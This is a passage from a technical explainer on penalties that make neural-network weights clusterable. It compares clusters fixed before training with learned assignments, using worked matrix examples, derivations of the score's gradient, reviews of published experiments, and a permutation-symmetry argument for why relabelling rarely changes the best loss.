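# Fixed and Learned Cluster Assignments in Penalties That Make Neural Network Weights Clusterable

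## What is a weight-clusterability penalty?

A weight-clusterability penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective that pushes the neurons to divide into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Interpretability researchers use such penalties in the hope of getting a network whose groups they can analyze separately. Any penalty of this kind needs a way to assign neurons to groups. The assignment can be fixed before training, or it can change along with the weights. Both designs exist, but few studies compare them directly.

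### Neurons, weights and the training loss

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The weights between two neighbouring layers form the weight matrix W. The entry W<sub>ij</sub>, in row i and column j, is the weight on the connection from input neuron i to output neuron j. The further this weight is from zero, in either direction, the more strongly the input neuron affects the output neuron.

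Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples. For classification this is normally the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the right answer. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

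A penalty changes the quantity that gradient descent minimises. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, add a clusterability term to the cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{CE} - \lambda C$$

Here C is a score between 0 and 1 for how cleanly the weights divide into groups, and λ is the penalty strength. Because of the minus sign, raising C lowers L, which training minimizes. When λ = 0, the penalty has no effect. Where accuracy and C conflict, a larger λ results in a greater loss of accuracy for the same gain in C. If the penalty covers several weight matrices, each matrix contributes its own term.

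### Reasons for wanting separable clusters

One reason to make weights clusterable is to make the network easier to analyze. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an engineer can inspect the parts of a modular system one at a time and then combine what they learn about each. This works only if the parts interact little, so Golechha and colleagues train for weak interaction directly instead of searching for it after training.

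The other reason is that a developer may want to delete the part of a network that carries a dangerous skill and keep the rest. Evidence that this can work comes from related methods that are not clusterability penalties. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to a language model and use labels on the training data to decide which module each batch updates. Switching a module off then removes its skill. In a test on children's stories, the model did nearly as well as an ordinary one on topics whose module was on, and clearly worse on topics whose module was off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted material and set them to zero after training, which leaves the model's other knowledge "mostly intact". Both methods rely on data labels to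 separate the parts, so they show that removable parts are useful but cannot show that a penalty on the weights will produce them.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) distinguishes structural modularity, where the weights concentrate inside groups, from usage-based modularity, where different inputs activate different groups. A clusterability penalty acts only on structure, so a network can score perfectly on it even if every cluster takes part in every task.

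### The weight graph and the clusterability score

Both standard measures start by treating the network as a graph. In this **weight graph**, each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. Filan and colleagues include the input pixels and final outputs as nodes and leave out the biases. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they use whole channels as nodes and sum the absolute values in each filter slice to get the edge strength.

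A **cluster assignment** gives every neuron one of k labels, and neurons that share a label form a cluster. A **cross-cluster weight** connects two neurons with different labels. A clusterability penalty is meant to shrink these weights.

The **clusterability score** C, as Golechha and colleagues define it for a single weight matrix, is the share of the squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all } i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

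C is 1 when every cross-cluster weight is zero. Squaring makes a single large cross-cluster weight count for more than several small ones with the same total.

C also has a derivative, so gradient descent can act on it. Write S for the total squared weight in the matrix. A short calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{2W_{ij}(1-C)}{S} \text{ inside a cluster,} \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}} = -\frac{2W_{ij}C}{S} \text{ across clusters.}$$

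So the penalty makes in-cluster weights larger and cross-cluster weights smaller, each in proportion to its present size, unlike ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights alike. Doubling every weight in the matrix does not change C, because C depends only on how the weight is distributed. The formula uses the cluster labels at every step, so if a neuron changes cluster, the penalty starts enlarging weights that it was shrinking.

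### The normalized cut

Filan and colleagues measure the whole network at once, with the **normalized cut**, or n-cut. The degree of a neuron is the sum of the strengths of its edges. The volume of a cluster X, written vol(X), is the sum of the degrees of its neurons. If W(X, X̄) stands for the total strength of the edges that leave X, then

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \ldots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

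Lower is cleaner. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the n-cut lies between 0 and k.

Dividing the n-cut by k makes it easier to interpret. Filan and colleagues show that if you pick one of the k clusters uniformly at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the probability that the edge leaves the cluster is exactly n-cut/k. This is only roughly the share of weight that crosses a boundary, because a small cluster counts as much as a large one. Filan and colleagues' randomly initialized networks with four hidden layers had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 at k = 12, so about 85% to 87% of the weight crossed a boundary before any training.

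Without the division by volume, the smallest cut of a graph often just separates one weakly connected neuron from the rest. Even with the division, the measure can mislead. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero because a small group of neurons was almost disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks because the value reflected little about most of the neurons. C has no such correction, so it is 1 whenever every neuron has the same label, whatever the weights are.

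C uses squared weights and usually describes one matrix, while the n-cut uses absolute weights and describes the whole graph. A C of 0.8 in one paper and an n-cut/k of 0.2 in another therefore do not necessarily mean that the two networks are equally clusterable.

### The same weights under two sets of labels

An invented layer with four input neurons and four output neurons is enough to show how much the labels matter.

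| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The squared weights add up to 9 in each row and to 36 in total. Let k = 2, and let the output clusters be {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

Suppose the input clusters are also {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so that inputs 1 and 2 belong with outputs 1 and 2. Inputs 1 and 4 then each have 8 of their 9 units of squared weight inside their cluster, while inputs 2 and 3 each have only 1. The total inside clusters is 18, so C = 18/36 = 0.5, which is the chance level for two equal clusters.

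Now let the input clusters be {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every input neuron has 8 of its 9 units inside its cluster, the total is 32, and C = 32/36 = 0.89. No weight has changed. Listing the rows in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 makes the structure visible:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

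The second labels also give a lower n-cut. Every neuron in this graph has degree 5, so each cluster of two inputs and two outputs has volume 20. Under the first labels, edges of total strength 10 run between the clusters, and the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1. Under the second labels, it is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the share of weight that crosses between clusters, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The corresponding share of squared weight, 1 − C, falls further, from 0.5 to 0.11, because the remaining cross-cluster weights are all small and squaring reduces their share of the total.

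There are six ways to assign two of the four inputs to each output cluster. Four of them score 0.5, one scores 0.89 and one scores 0.11, so the average is exactly 0.5. Labels chosen without looking at the weights will probably miss the structure in this layer.

### Fixed and learned assignment

A penalty applied to this layer can raise C either by keeping the first labels and shrinking the weights that connect neurons with different labels, or by changing the labels to fit the weights.

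Keeping the first labels means that gradient descent would have to remove six non-zero weights to reach C = 1, including four of the largest in the matrix. If input 2 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the original layer outputs (0, 1, 2, 2). Without the cross-cluster weights it outputs (0, 1, 0, 0), so most of the signal is lost. Under the second labels, reaching C = 1 means removing four weights of size 1, and the same input produces (0, 0, 2, 2).

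This describes a layer whose weights already have a pattern, but penalties usually act while the pattern is still forming. Before training, the neurons of a hidden layer have no settled roles. If the penalty is present from the start, the network may learn a pattern that fits the labels, in which case arbitrary labels do little harm. The main disagreement over the two designs is how far this argument holds.

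In a **fixed assignment**, the analyst chooses the labels before applying the penalty and never changes them. Golechha and colleagues, for example, cut each layer into contiguous blocks of equal size, regardless of the weights. Rossigneux and Haroun likewise describe the approach as a penalty that gathers weights inside "pre-defined module groups". The method takes little compute and gives the analyst clusters of known size and location.

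In a **learned assignment**, the labels can change during training. One way is to move neurons between clusters in discrete steps. A layer of 64 neurons has more than 10<sup>35</sup> divisions into four labelled clusters of equal size, too many to check, so any practical method has to search selectively. The other way is to replace each label with a set of membership probabilities, called a soft assignment, and let gradient descent adjust them together with the weights. *SplitNet* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of a related method. It learns matrices that assign features and classes to groups, and was designed to produce a smaller network that runs in parallel on several machines.

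Some penalties contain no cluster labels. Filan and colleagues also penalise certain eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weight graph, which are small when the graph is close to splitting into disconnected pieces. An algorithm finds the clusters after training. This is closer to learned than to fixed assignment, because the likely division changes as the weights change.

Learned labels bring two complications that fixed labels avoid. First, C is 1 when all neurons share a label, so a learned assignment needs a balance constraint, which is a rule or extra loss term that stops most neurons from ending up in one cluster. Second, a hidden neuron is an output of one weight matrix and an input of the next, and Golechha and colleagues note that clusters can span several layers only if the neuron has the same label in both. Moving inputs 2 and 3 in the example improves this layer but could make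 the previous layer less clusterable.

The example also shows that C can rise either because the weights have become more clusterable or merely because the labels fit the same weights better. At λ = 40, the strength at which Golechha and colleagues report results, relabelling alone would lower the training objective in the example by about 15.6 without changing what the layer computes. For comparison, a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

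Choosing between the designs raises three questions. Does letting neurons change cluster leave less cross-cluster weight at the same accuracy, when the balance and the number of clusters are equal? How does the answer depend on k, which someone has to choose in either design? Do learned labels settle during training, or do neurons keep moving? The usual check for this last question is churn, the share of neurons that change cluster between two saved versions of the network after the cluster names have been matched. In the example, two of the eight neurons move, so churn is 25%.

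## What happens when the clusters are fixed before training?

When an analyst fixes the clusters before training, a penalty can move nearly all of a layer's squared weight into them. Performance seems to suffer little on simple tasks, though at least one language model got worse. Arbitrary clusters seem to work about as well as clusters chosen to fit the network, but the only evidence is a brief remark without final scores.

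Most of the experiments come from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), whose paper was earlier titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. Filan and colleagues tried a related method with no penalty, in which the fixed groups affect only the initial weights.

### Clusters in an ordinarily trained network

Golechha and colleagues first measured how clusterable a network is without any penalty. Since a layer has too many possible divisions to check, they used spectral clustering, which looks for groups in the strongest patterns of a matrix. Their version handles one weight matrix at a time, in three steps:

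1. Divide each entry by the square roots of its row total and its column total, so that neurons with large weights do not dominate.
2. Break the matrix into patterns ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition) and keep the strongest k. Each neuron now has k coordinates, which describe how much it takes part in each pattern.
3. Group neurons with similar coordinates, using the k-means algorithm once for the input neurons and once for the output neurons.

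The matrix can contain the weights, because strongly connected neurons probably belong together. It can also contain the similarity of the weights' gradients during training, because weights that change together may belong to the same computation.

Both versions were applied to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With two clusters, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. The gradient-based version did slightly better than the weight-based one, but neither was far above the random level of 1/k, where k is the number of clusters.

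Even 0.6 may overstate the structure, because the random level is 1/k only when the clusters are equal in size, and spectral clustering can produce unequal ones. If one cluster held 72% of the input neurons and 72% of the output neurons, a matrix with no structure would score about 0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60.

### The training procedure

The procedure for training with fixed clusters has four steps:

1. **Train normally for t steps.** This gives simple features time to form before the penalty begins. Golechha and colleagues found that their results did not vary with t, so they skip this step in most experiments (t = 0).
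2. **Choose the clusters.** They cut each layer into contiguous blocks of equal size. With four clusters in a layer of 64 neurons, neurons 1 to 16 form the first cluster, neurons 17 to 32 the second, and so on. Before training, the order of the hidden neurons carries no information, so these blocks are effectively random groups.
3. **Add the penalty.** The loss becomes the cross-entropy minus λC.
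4. **Train to the end on the combined loss.** The cluster labels stay the same throughout.

A matrix between two layers of 64 neurons has 4,096 weights. With four equal clusters, 1,024 of them lie inside clusters and 3,072 connect different clusters, so C starts at about 0.25.

The paper by Golechha and colleagues is inconsistent on two details. The penalty has a minus sign in its definition but a plus sign in the description of the training procedure. The plus sign makes sense only if the penalty term there stands for −C. The value of λ is 40 in the text but 20 in the table of settings, and they report that results were stable across various values.

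The penalty is very strong at both λ = 20 and λ = 40. Raising C from 0.25 to 1 in a single matrix lowers the loss by 15 at λ = 20 and by 30 at λ = 40, while going from uniform guessing to perfect ten-class classification lowers it by only 2.3.

### How the penalty acts on one weight

The quotient rule yields both gradient formulas given earlier as a single expression. Write N for the squared weight inside clusters, so that C = N/S, where S is again the total squared weight. For a weight w, let I be 1 inside a cluster and 0 between clusters. A small increase in w changes S at the rate 2w and N at the rate 2wI, so

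$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = \frac{2wI \cdot S - N \cdot 2w}{S^2} = \frac{2w(I - C)}{S}$$

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight by ηλ times this amount. The penalty therefore multiplies the weight at each step by

$$1 + \frac{2\eta\lambda(I - C)}{S}$$

For a weight inside a cluster, this factor is slightly above 1. For a cross-cluster weight it is 1 − 2ηλC/S, which is slightly below 1 when the learning rate is small, so the weight loses a percentage of its current size at each step. At 1% per step, it would fall to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000, but never reach exactly zero. By contrast, an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pulls equally hard on small and large weights, so it can push a weight all the way to zero.

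The task also keeps some cross-cluster weights from shrinking. Suppose the cross-entropy pulls a weight away from zero with strength g. The weight stops shrinking when the two pulls balance, which happens at

$$|w| = \frac{gS}{2\lambda C}$$

Cross-cluster weights that matter more for the task therefore stay larger. A higher λ makes them smaller, at a greater cost to the task.

If the penalty acts alone and the steps are small, the same formula implies that growth inside clusters exactly offsets shrinkage between them, so S stays constant. The ratio C/(1 − C) then grows at a constant percentage rate, so C rises fastest around 0.5 and slows down as it approaches 1.

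A C close to 1 can still leave a noticeable amount of weight between clusters. Suppose the 64 × 64 matrix reaches C = 0.99, and that the weights inside and between clusters differ only in scale. Cross-cluster weights are then typically about 6% as large as weights inside clusters, but they are three times as numerous, so they make up about 15% of the total absolute weight. These figures follow from the definition of C and were not measured in a trained network.

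The experiments used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size. Large and small weights move by roughly similar amounts, so cross-cluster weights shrink more evenly and eventually fluctuate around zero. Adam may also explain why λ made little difference. Its step sizes depend little on the overall scale of the loss, so once the penalty dominates the gradient, doubling λ barely changes the steps.

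With either optimizer, an analyst who wants a complete split has to delete the remaining cross-cluster weights after training and then check how much accuracy the network loses.

### Separation and its cost in four networks

For CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues used a network with one convolutional layer of 16 channels and two fully connected layers of 64 neurons, with four clusters. They report that the clustered network has an accuracy above 95% on every class. This is probably accuracy on the training images, because Filan and colleagues trained a much deeper network, a version of VGG-16, on the same dataset and got only 86% to 91% on test images. If so, the clustered network can still fit its training data, but the result is little evidence of how much clustering reduces accuracy on new images.

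**Modular addition.** Golechha and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models. They report that the network solved the task fully while every penalised component became completely clusterable. The network's internal representation of the numbers was also very similar to what earlier work had found in ordinary transformers, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm. This is the clearest success for fixed clusters, but the task is simple and the network may have had more capacity than it needed.

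**GPT-2 small** is a harder test because it is already trained, and arbitrary clusters cut across whatever structure its weights have. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and penalised its MLP layers, the fully connected parts that alternate with attention. For each layer's input and output matrices, they trained until C stopped rising or performance began to fall, and recorded the highest C reached. The input matrices reached a higher C than the output matrices in every layer except the first, so some parts of the model were easier to separate than others. In Pythia-70m, another small language model, two epochs of fine-tuning brought C above 0.94 for every number of clusters they tried.

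Another experiment tested whether the clusters in GPT-2 can work independently. It used examples that the full model got right, keeping one of the four clusters on and switching the other three off. In the ordinary fine-tuned model, about 30% of the examples needed more than one cluster, compared with about 1% in the clustered model.

This apparently strong functional separation may only reflect clusters duplicating each other. For many examples in the clustered model, three of the four clusters could each produce the right answer alone. Deleting one cluster would then do little to remove a skill, because the other clusters would still have it.

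Golechha and colleagues also split Gemma-1B, a larger language model, into four clusters and tested it on chemistry questions. The clustered model performed worse. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that overall performance did not fall in the models and tasks it covered, and the Gemma-1B result shows that this conclusion does not extend to every model.

### Arbitrary clusters and clusters found from gradients

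Golechha and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the fixed clusters, which is the closest their experiments come to comparing fixed and learned assignment. Step 2 of the procedure works with any clustering method, so they tried both arbitrary clusters and the gradient-based version of spectral clustering. The spectral method gave "slightly better initializations", meaning that C was a little higher when the penalty began. But "the gains do not remain after our training", so they used arbitrary clusters.

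The paper plots C before the penalty is applied for weight-based, gradient-based and random clusters, over a range of numbers of clusters. It does not report C after training for either choice, or the accuracy of the two resulting networks, so it is unclear whether the final scores were identical or how much each choice reduced performance.

A small initial advantage in C would probably disappear under such a strong penalty. Suppose arbitrary clusters start at C = 0.25 and gradient-based clusters at 0.35. If the penalty acts alone under plain gradient descent, the higher start shortens the time to reach 0.99 by only about 8%. After that, both networks are close to the maximum, so their C scores can barely differ. Better clusters might still allow higher accuracy at the same C, or the same separation with a smaller λ, but checking this would require the networks' accuracy figures as well as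 their final C scores.

The comparison also involves only fixed assignments. The gradient-based clusters depend on the network, but the labels stay the same once the penalty begins. The result suggests that a better initial choice does not lead to a higher final C, but the comparison does not test whether moving neurons between clusters during training would help.

### The 2024 workshop version

An earlier version of the method did use clusters found from the network. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained small image classifiers for one epoch (one pass through the training data), used spectral clustering on the weights to find four clusters, and then trained for ten more epochs with a penalty they called the "enmeshment loss". The assignment is still fixed, because it does not change during those ten epochs.

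| | 2024 workshop version | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training first | 1 epoch | Usually none |
| Choice of clusters | Spectral clustering of the weights | Contiguous blocks of equal size |
| Score | Share of weight inside clusters, not squared | Share of squared weight inside clusters |
| λ | 20 | 40 in the text, 20 in the table |
| Reported separation | 0.99 on image classifiers | Complete on modular addition, above 0.94 on Pythia-70m |

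The networks in the workshop version performed about as well as the originals. Together, the two versions suggest that both arbitrary and weight-based clusters can lead to almost complete separation. But they use different networks, tasks and scores, so the table cannot show which choice works better.

Positive and negative weights can also cancel in the unsquared score, so the result may not be a share between 0 and 1. If a matrix has two weights of 1 inside clusters and two weights of −0.5 between them, the formula gives 2/(2 − 1) = 2. With squared weights, the same matrix scores 2/2.5 = 0.8. In the 2025 paper, Golechha and colleagues list the lack of cancellation and the heavier penalty on large weights as advantages of their new score.

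The two versions seem to share some experiments. In the workshop version, Golechha and colleagues measured how much of the CIFAR-10 network each class needs by automatically removing every connection that does not contribute to that class. On average, the parts that remained were 61.25% larger in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The 2025 paper reports the same average. Two separate sets of training runs would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so some of the 2025 paper's CIFAR-10 results may come from networks with weight-based clusters, which would weaken its evidence for arbitrary clusters on that dataset. Golechha withdrew the preprint of the workshop version in July 2025.

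### Fixed groups in the initial weights

Filan and colleagues used arbitrary groups in a much lighter way. They gave each hidden neuron one of c random tags before training and then rescaled the initial weights once:

- They multiplied each weight between neurons with different tags by β, a number between 0 and 1.
- They multiplied each weight between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

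After that, training proceeded as usual, with no penalty. The rescaling keeps the average absolute weight the same. If the tags are equally common, a share 1/c of the weights connects neurons with the same tag, and the average multiplier is

$$\frac{1}{c}\left[1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)\right] + \frac{c-1}{c}\,\beta = 1$$

For multilayer networks, Filan and colleagues chose c = 10 and β = 0.6, which multiplied weights within a tag by 4.6 and weights between tags by 0.6. In the matrices between hidden layers, the share of absolute weight within tags rose from 10% to 46%. The first matrix, which contains about half of the network's weights, was not rescaled because the pixel inputs have no tags.

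The method was tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The networks were measured again after pruning, which gradually removed 90% of the weights while training continued. The table gives averages over five networks per condition. A lower n-cut means cleaner clusters.

| Network and dataset | Pruned | N-cut, ordinary start | N-cut, tagged start | Test accuracy, ordinary start | Test accuracy, tagged start |
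|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer, MNIST | No | 10.02 | 8.72 | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Multilayer, MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Multilayer, Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 8.75 | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| Multilayer, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | No | 10.69 | 10.53 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.64 | 10.57 | 92.2% | 92.1% |
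| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10.38 | 10.36 | 92.2% | 92.3% |

In the multilayer networks, the tagged start clearly lowered the n-cut with essentially no loss of accuracy. On MNIST, the n-cut divided by the 12 clusters used in the measurement fell from 0.84 to 0.73 without pruning and from 0.74 to 0.48 with it. Pruning probably helps because it removes small weights, and the weights between tags start out small. It also sets them to exactly zero, which the clusterability penalty does not do.

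These results show that ordinary training does not necessarily erase an arbitrary division, even when nothing maintains it. The neurons may not have stayed in their original groups, though. Filan and colleagues calculated the n-cut from a new spectral clustering of each trained network, with 12 clusters instead of the 10 tags, so a network could score well even if many neurons had moved away from the group their tag suggested.

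The effect was much weaker in convolutional networks. Without pruning, it was small but consistent. All ten tagged networks were more clusterable than 50 random rearrangements of their own weights, as was one of the ten ordinary networks. After pruning, none of the tagged or ordinary networks passed this test.

Part of the difference may come from β. Filan and colleagues set it to 0.8 for the convolutional networks, which raises the initial share of weight within tags from 10% to 28%, half the increase in the multilayer networks. But on MNIST without pruning, the n-cut fell by 0.16 in the convolutional networks and 1.31 in the multilayer networks, so β may not explain the whole gap. Testing both types of network with the same β would show how much of the gap comes from the architecture.

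## Why would letting neurons change cluster help?

Letting neurons change cluster should help very little when a network is trained from scratch. The hidden neurons of an ordinary layer are interchangeable, so the network can perform equally well under any assignment with the same cluster sizes. That would explain why Golechha and colleagues saw no lasting gain from clusters found from gradients. Learned assignments should matter more when the neurons already have distinct roles, or when something in the network prevents them from being interchangeable.

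### The symmetry of hidden neurons

A hidden layer with n neurons passes on the sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, \sigma(u_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where u<sub>i</sub> holds the incoming weights of neuron i, b<sub>i</sub> is its bias, v<sub>i</sub> holds its outgoing weights, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU. Suppose two neurons change places and take all their weights and biases with them. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so f stays the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace this permutation symmetry to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. It requires every neuron in the layer to use the same σ.

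The neurons in each hidden layer can be reordered separately. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a network with hidden layers of widths n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, … has at least n<sub>1</sub>! × n<sub>2</sub>! × … reorderings. A single layer of 64 neurons has about 10<sup>89</sup>.

### Why the best loss is the same for all labels

The symmetry is well known. The following proof applies it to the clusterability penalty and is a derivation, not a published result.

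Let g and g′ be two fixed assignments with the same cluster sizes in every hidden layer and the same labels for the inputs and outputs.

1. Because the sizes match, some reordering π moves every neuron that has label c under g to a position that has label c under g′.
2. Apply π to a network with weights θ. The network computes the same function, so its cross-entropy does not change.
3. Every weight keeps its value, and the neurons at both of its ends keep their labels. The reordered network therefore has the same C under g′ as the original has under g.
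4. The total loss L is the cross-entropy minus λC, so L(πθ, g′) = L(θ, g) for every θ.

Since π is reversible, the two losses take exactly the same values over all possible weights, and so

$$\min_\theta L(\theta, g') = \min_\theta L(\theta, g)$$

Ordinary weight decay does not affect the proof. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) points out that the most popular regularizers also stay the same when neurons swap places.

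The 4 × 4 matrix from the first section shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose its four inputs are hidden neurons. If neurons 2 and 3 swap places along with all their weights, the network computes the same function, but C under the first labels, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, rises from 0.5 to 0.89. These labels therefore allow a high score, and the original score is lower only because of how the neurons are ordered.

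When neurons are interchangeable and cluster sizes are fixed, learning the assignment therefore cannot improve the best attainable loss. It can only help training reach that loss or, if the sizes can change, find better sizes. An analyst can give fixed clusters unequal sizes, but would have to know in advance which sizes suit the task. Unequal sizes also raise C by themselves, so any gain from better sizes should be compared with random clusters of the same sizes.

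A similar argument applies to the results that training reaches. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random initial weights are equally likely in any order, and that gradient-based training treats reordered neurons in the same way. Each training run under g therefore has an equally likely counterpart under g′, with the same loss at every step. Averaged over many random starts, no arbitrary assignment can beat another with the same cluster sizes, even if training often gets stuck. A method has to use the weights to choose the assignment if it is to do better.

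### Inputs, outputs and labels shared between layers

In the proof, the labels of the inputs and outputs stay fixed because these units have set meanings. Swapping two pixels, or the outputs for "cat" and "truck", changes what the network does.

A test problem from Liu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The network receives four numbers between −1 and 1 and has to compute

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

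The task splits perfectly if x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> share a cluster with y<sub>1</sub>, and x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> share one with y<sub>2</sub>. Liu and colleagues penalize long connections between neurons and let neurons, including inputs and outputs, change places. Their trained network had this split and reached a loss of 0.0074. Contiguous blocks would put x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> with y<sub>1</sub>. A network with no weights between clusters could then not use x<sub>4</sub> to compute y<sub>1</sub>, so its mean squared error on y<sub>1</sub> could not fall below 0.5, however its hidden neurons were arranged. Learned labels can therefore improve even the best attainable loss if the penalty covers the first or last weight matrix.

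When labels span several layers, the proof still holds if each hidden neuron has the same label in both of its matrices, because the label moves with the neuron. If each matrix has its own clustering, a neuron can have two different labels, and equal cluster sizes no longer guarantee that reordering can turn one assignment into another. Suppose a layer has four neurons and k = 2. With matching labels, two neurons have the pair (1, 1) and two have (2, 2). With separate clusterings, the pairs might be (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). In both cases, each cluster has two neurons in each matrix, but no reordering turns one set of pairs into the other.

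The two designs also allow different computations. When C = 1 in both matrices, matching labels create two separate paths through the network. With mixed pairs, information can pass from one cluster to the other through neurons whose label differs between the matrices. A method that learns labels for each matrix separately could therefore reach a lower loss by creating such neurons, but its clusters would not continue from one layer to the next.

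### Architectures with less freedom

Some architectures allow fewer reorderings. *Interfaces and Modules* notes that in a convolutional layer, whole channels can change places but positions within a filter cannot. Zhao and colleagues show that attention heads in a transformer can change places, as long as each head moves with all its weights. So four clusters that each contain one whole head are not equivalent to four same-sized clusters that each contain a quarter of every head.

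Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tie the order of the neurons in one layer to the order in another, so all the connected layers have to change order together. Bürgin and colleagues list residual connections among the features that break the symmetry of a single layer, along with fixed weights and sparse networks, in which some connections are permanently missing. The proof still works for a joint reordering, but only if the labels are the same in all the connected layers and the inputs and outputs can adjust.

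Breaking the symmetry in theory does not always make neurons distinct in practice. Bürgin and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from different random starts and averaging their weights. The averaged network should still work if each neuron takes on the same role in both networks, but it usually fails if the roles are in a different order.

With some connections permanently set to zero, simple averaging failed much as it did for ordinary networks, and reordering one network's neurons first helped about as much. The neurons were still nearly interchangeable, probably because a neuron with no connection to one pixel can often get similar information from correlated pixels. Fixing some weights at large constant values instead of zero made simple averaging work on MNIST and, to some degree, on CIFAR-10.

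In networks with 64 hidden neurons and large constant weights, averaging also reduced accuracy less when the data varied in more dimensions. The loss was 46.4 percentage points with 2 dimensions, 15.7 with 8, and 6.1 with 32, though each figure comes from just two pairs of networks. Still, the experiments suggest that arbitrary labels could do little harm in some architectures where the exact proof fails.

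### Networks that are already trained

The proof also applies to pretrained networks, because it is about the best loss over all possible weights. But fine-tuning starts from one set of weights and usually stays fairly close to it, so the labels determine which of the starting weights the penalty removes.

Suppose the 4 × 4 matrix belongs to a trained network that uses all its weights, and that its inputs are independent with mean zero and equal variance. The average squared size of the output is then proportional to the total squared weight. Deleting the cross-cluster weights reduces this average by half under the first labels, but by only 11% under the second, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. With the first labels, further training would have to rebuild the lost connections inside the clusters, which may take longer than the fine-tuning lasts.

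Real networks may gain much less from relabelling, because their weights have less structure to preserve. Spectral clustering found two clusters in Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Completely separating them would remove about 40% of the squared weight, compared with 50% for random clusters of equal size. Other labels might remove less, since spectral clustering is not guaranteed to find the best division.

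Methods for pruning language models face a similar problem. *PermLLM* (2025) prunes with a fixed pattern that sets N of every M consecutive weights to zero. The order of the channels determines which weights the pattern removes, so the method first learns an order that keeps the pruned model's output close to the original.

C can also rise in a ReLU network without any labels changing. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls positive-scaling symmetry. Rescaling neurons 2 and 3 in the example this way raises C under the first labels from 0.5 to 0.73. The clusters are no more separate than before, because the badly labelled neurons now send larger signals through smaller weights. A penalty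 on the previous matrix may limit this, but a high C under fixed labels is more reliable evidence of separation if deleting the cross-cluster weights does little damage.

### Getting stuck during training

Even when a good arrangement exists under the fixed labels, gradient descent may not reach it. Liu and colleagues report that with their penalty on connection length, gradient descent can get stuck in poor local minima that still have long connections, and that swapping neurons can avoid this.

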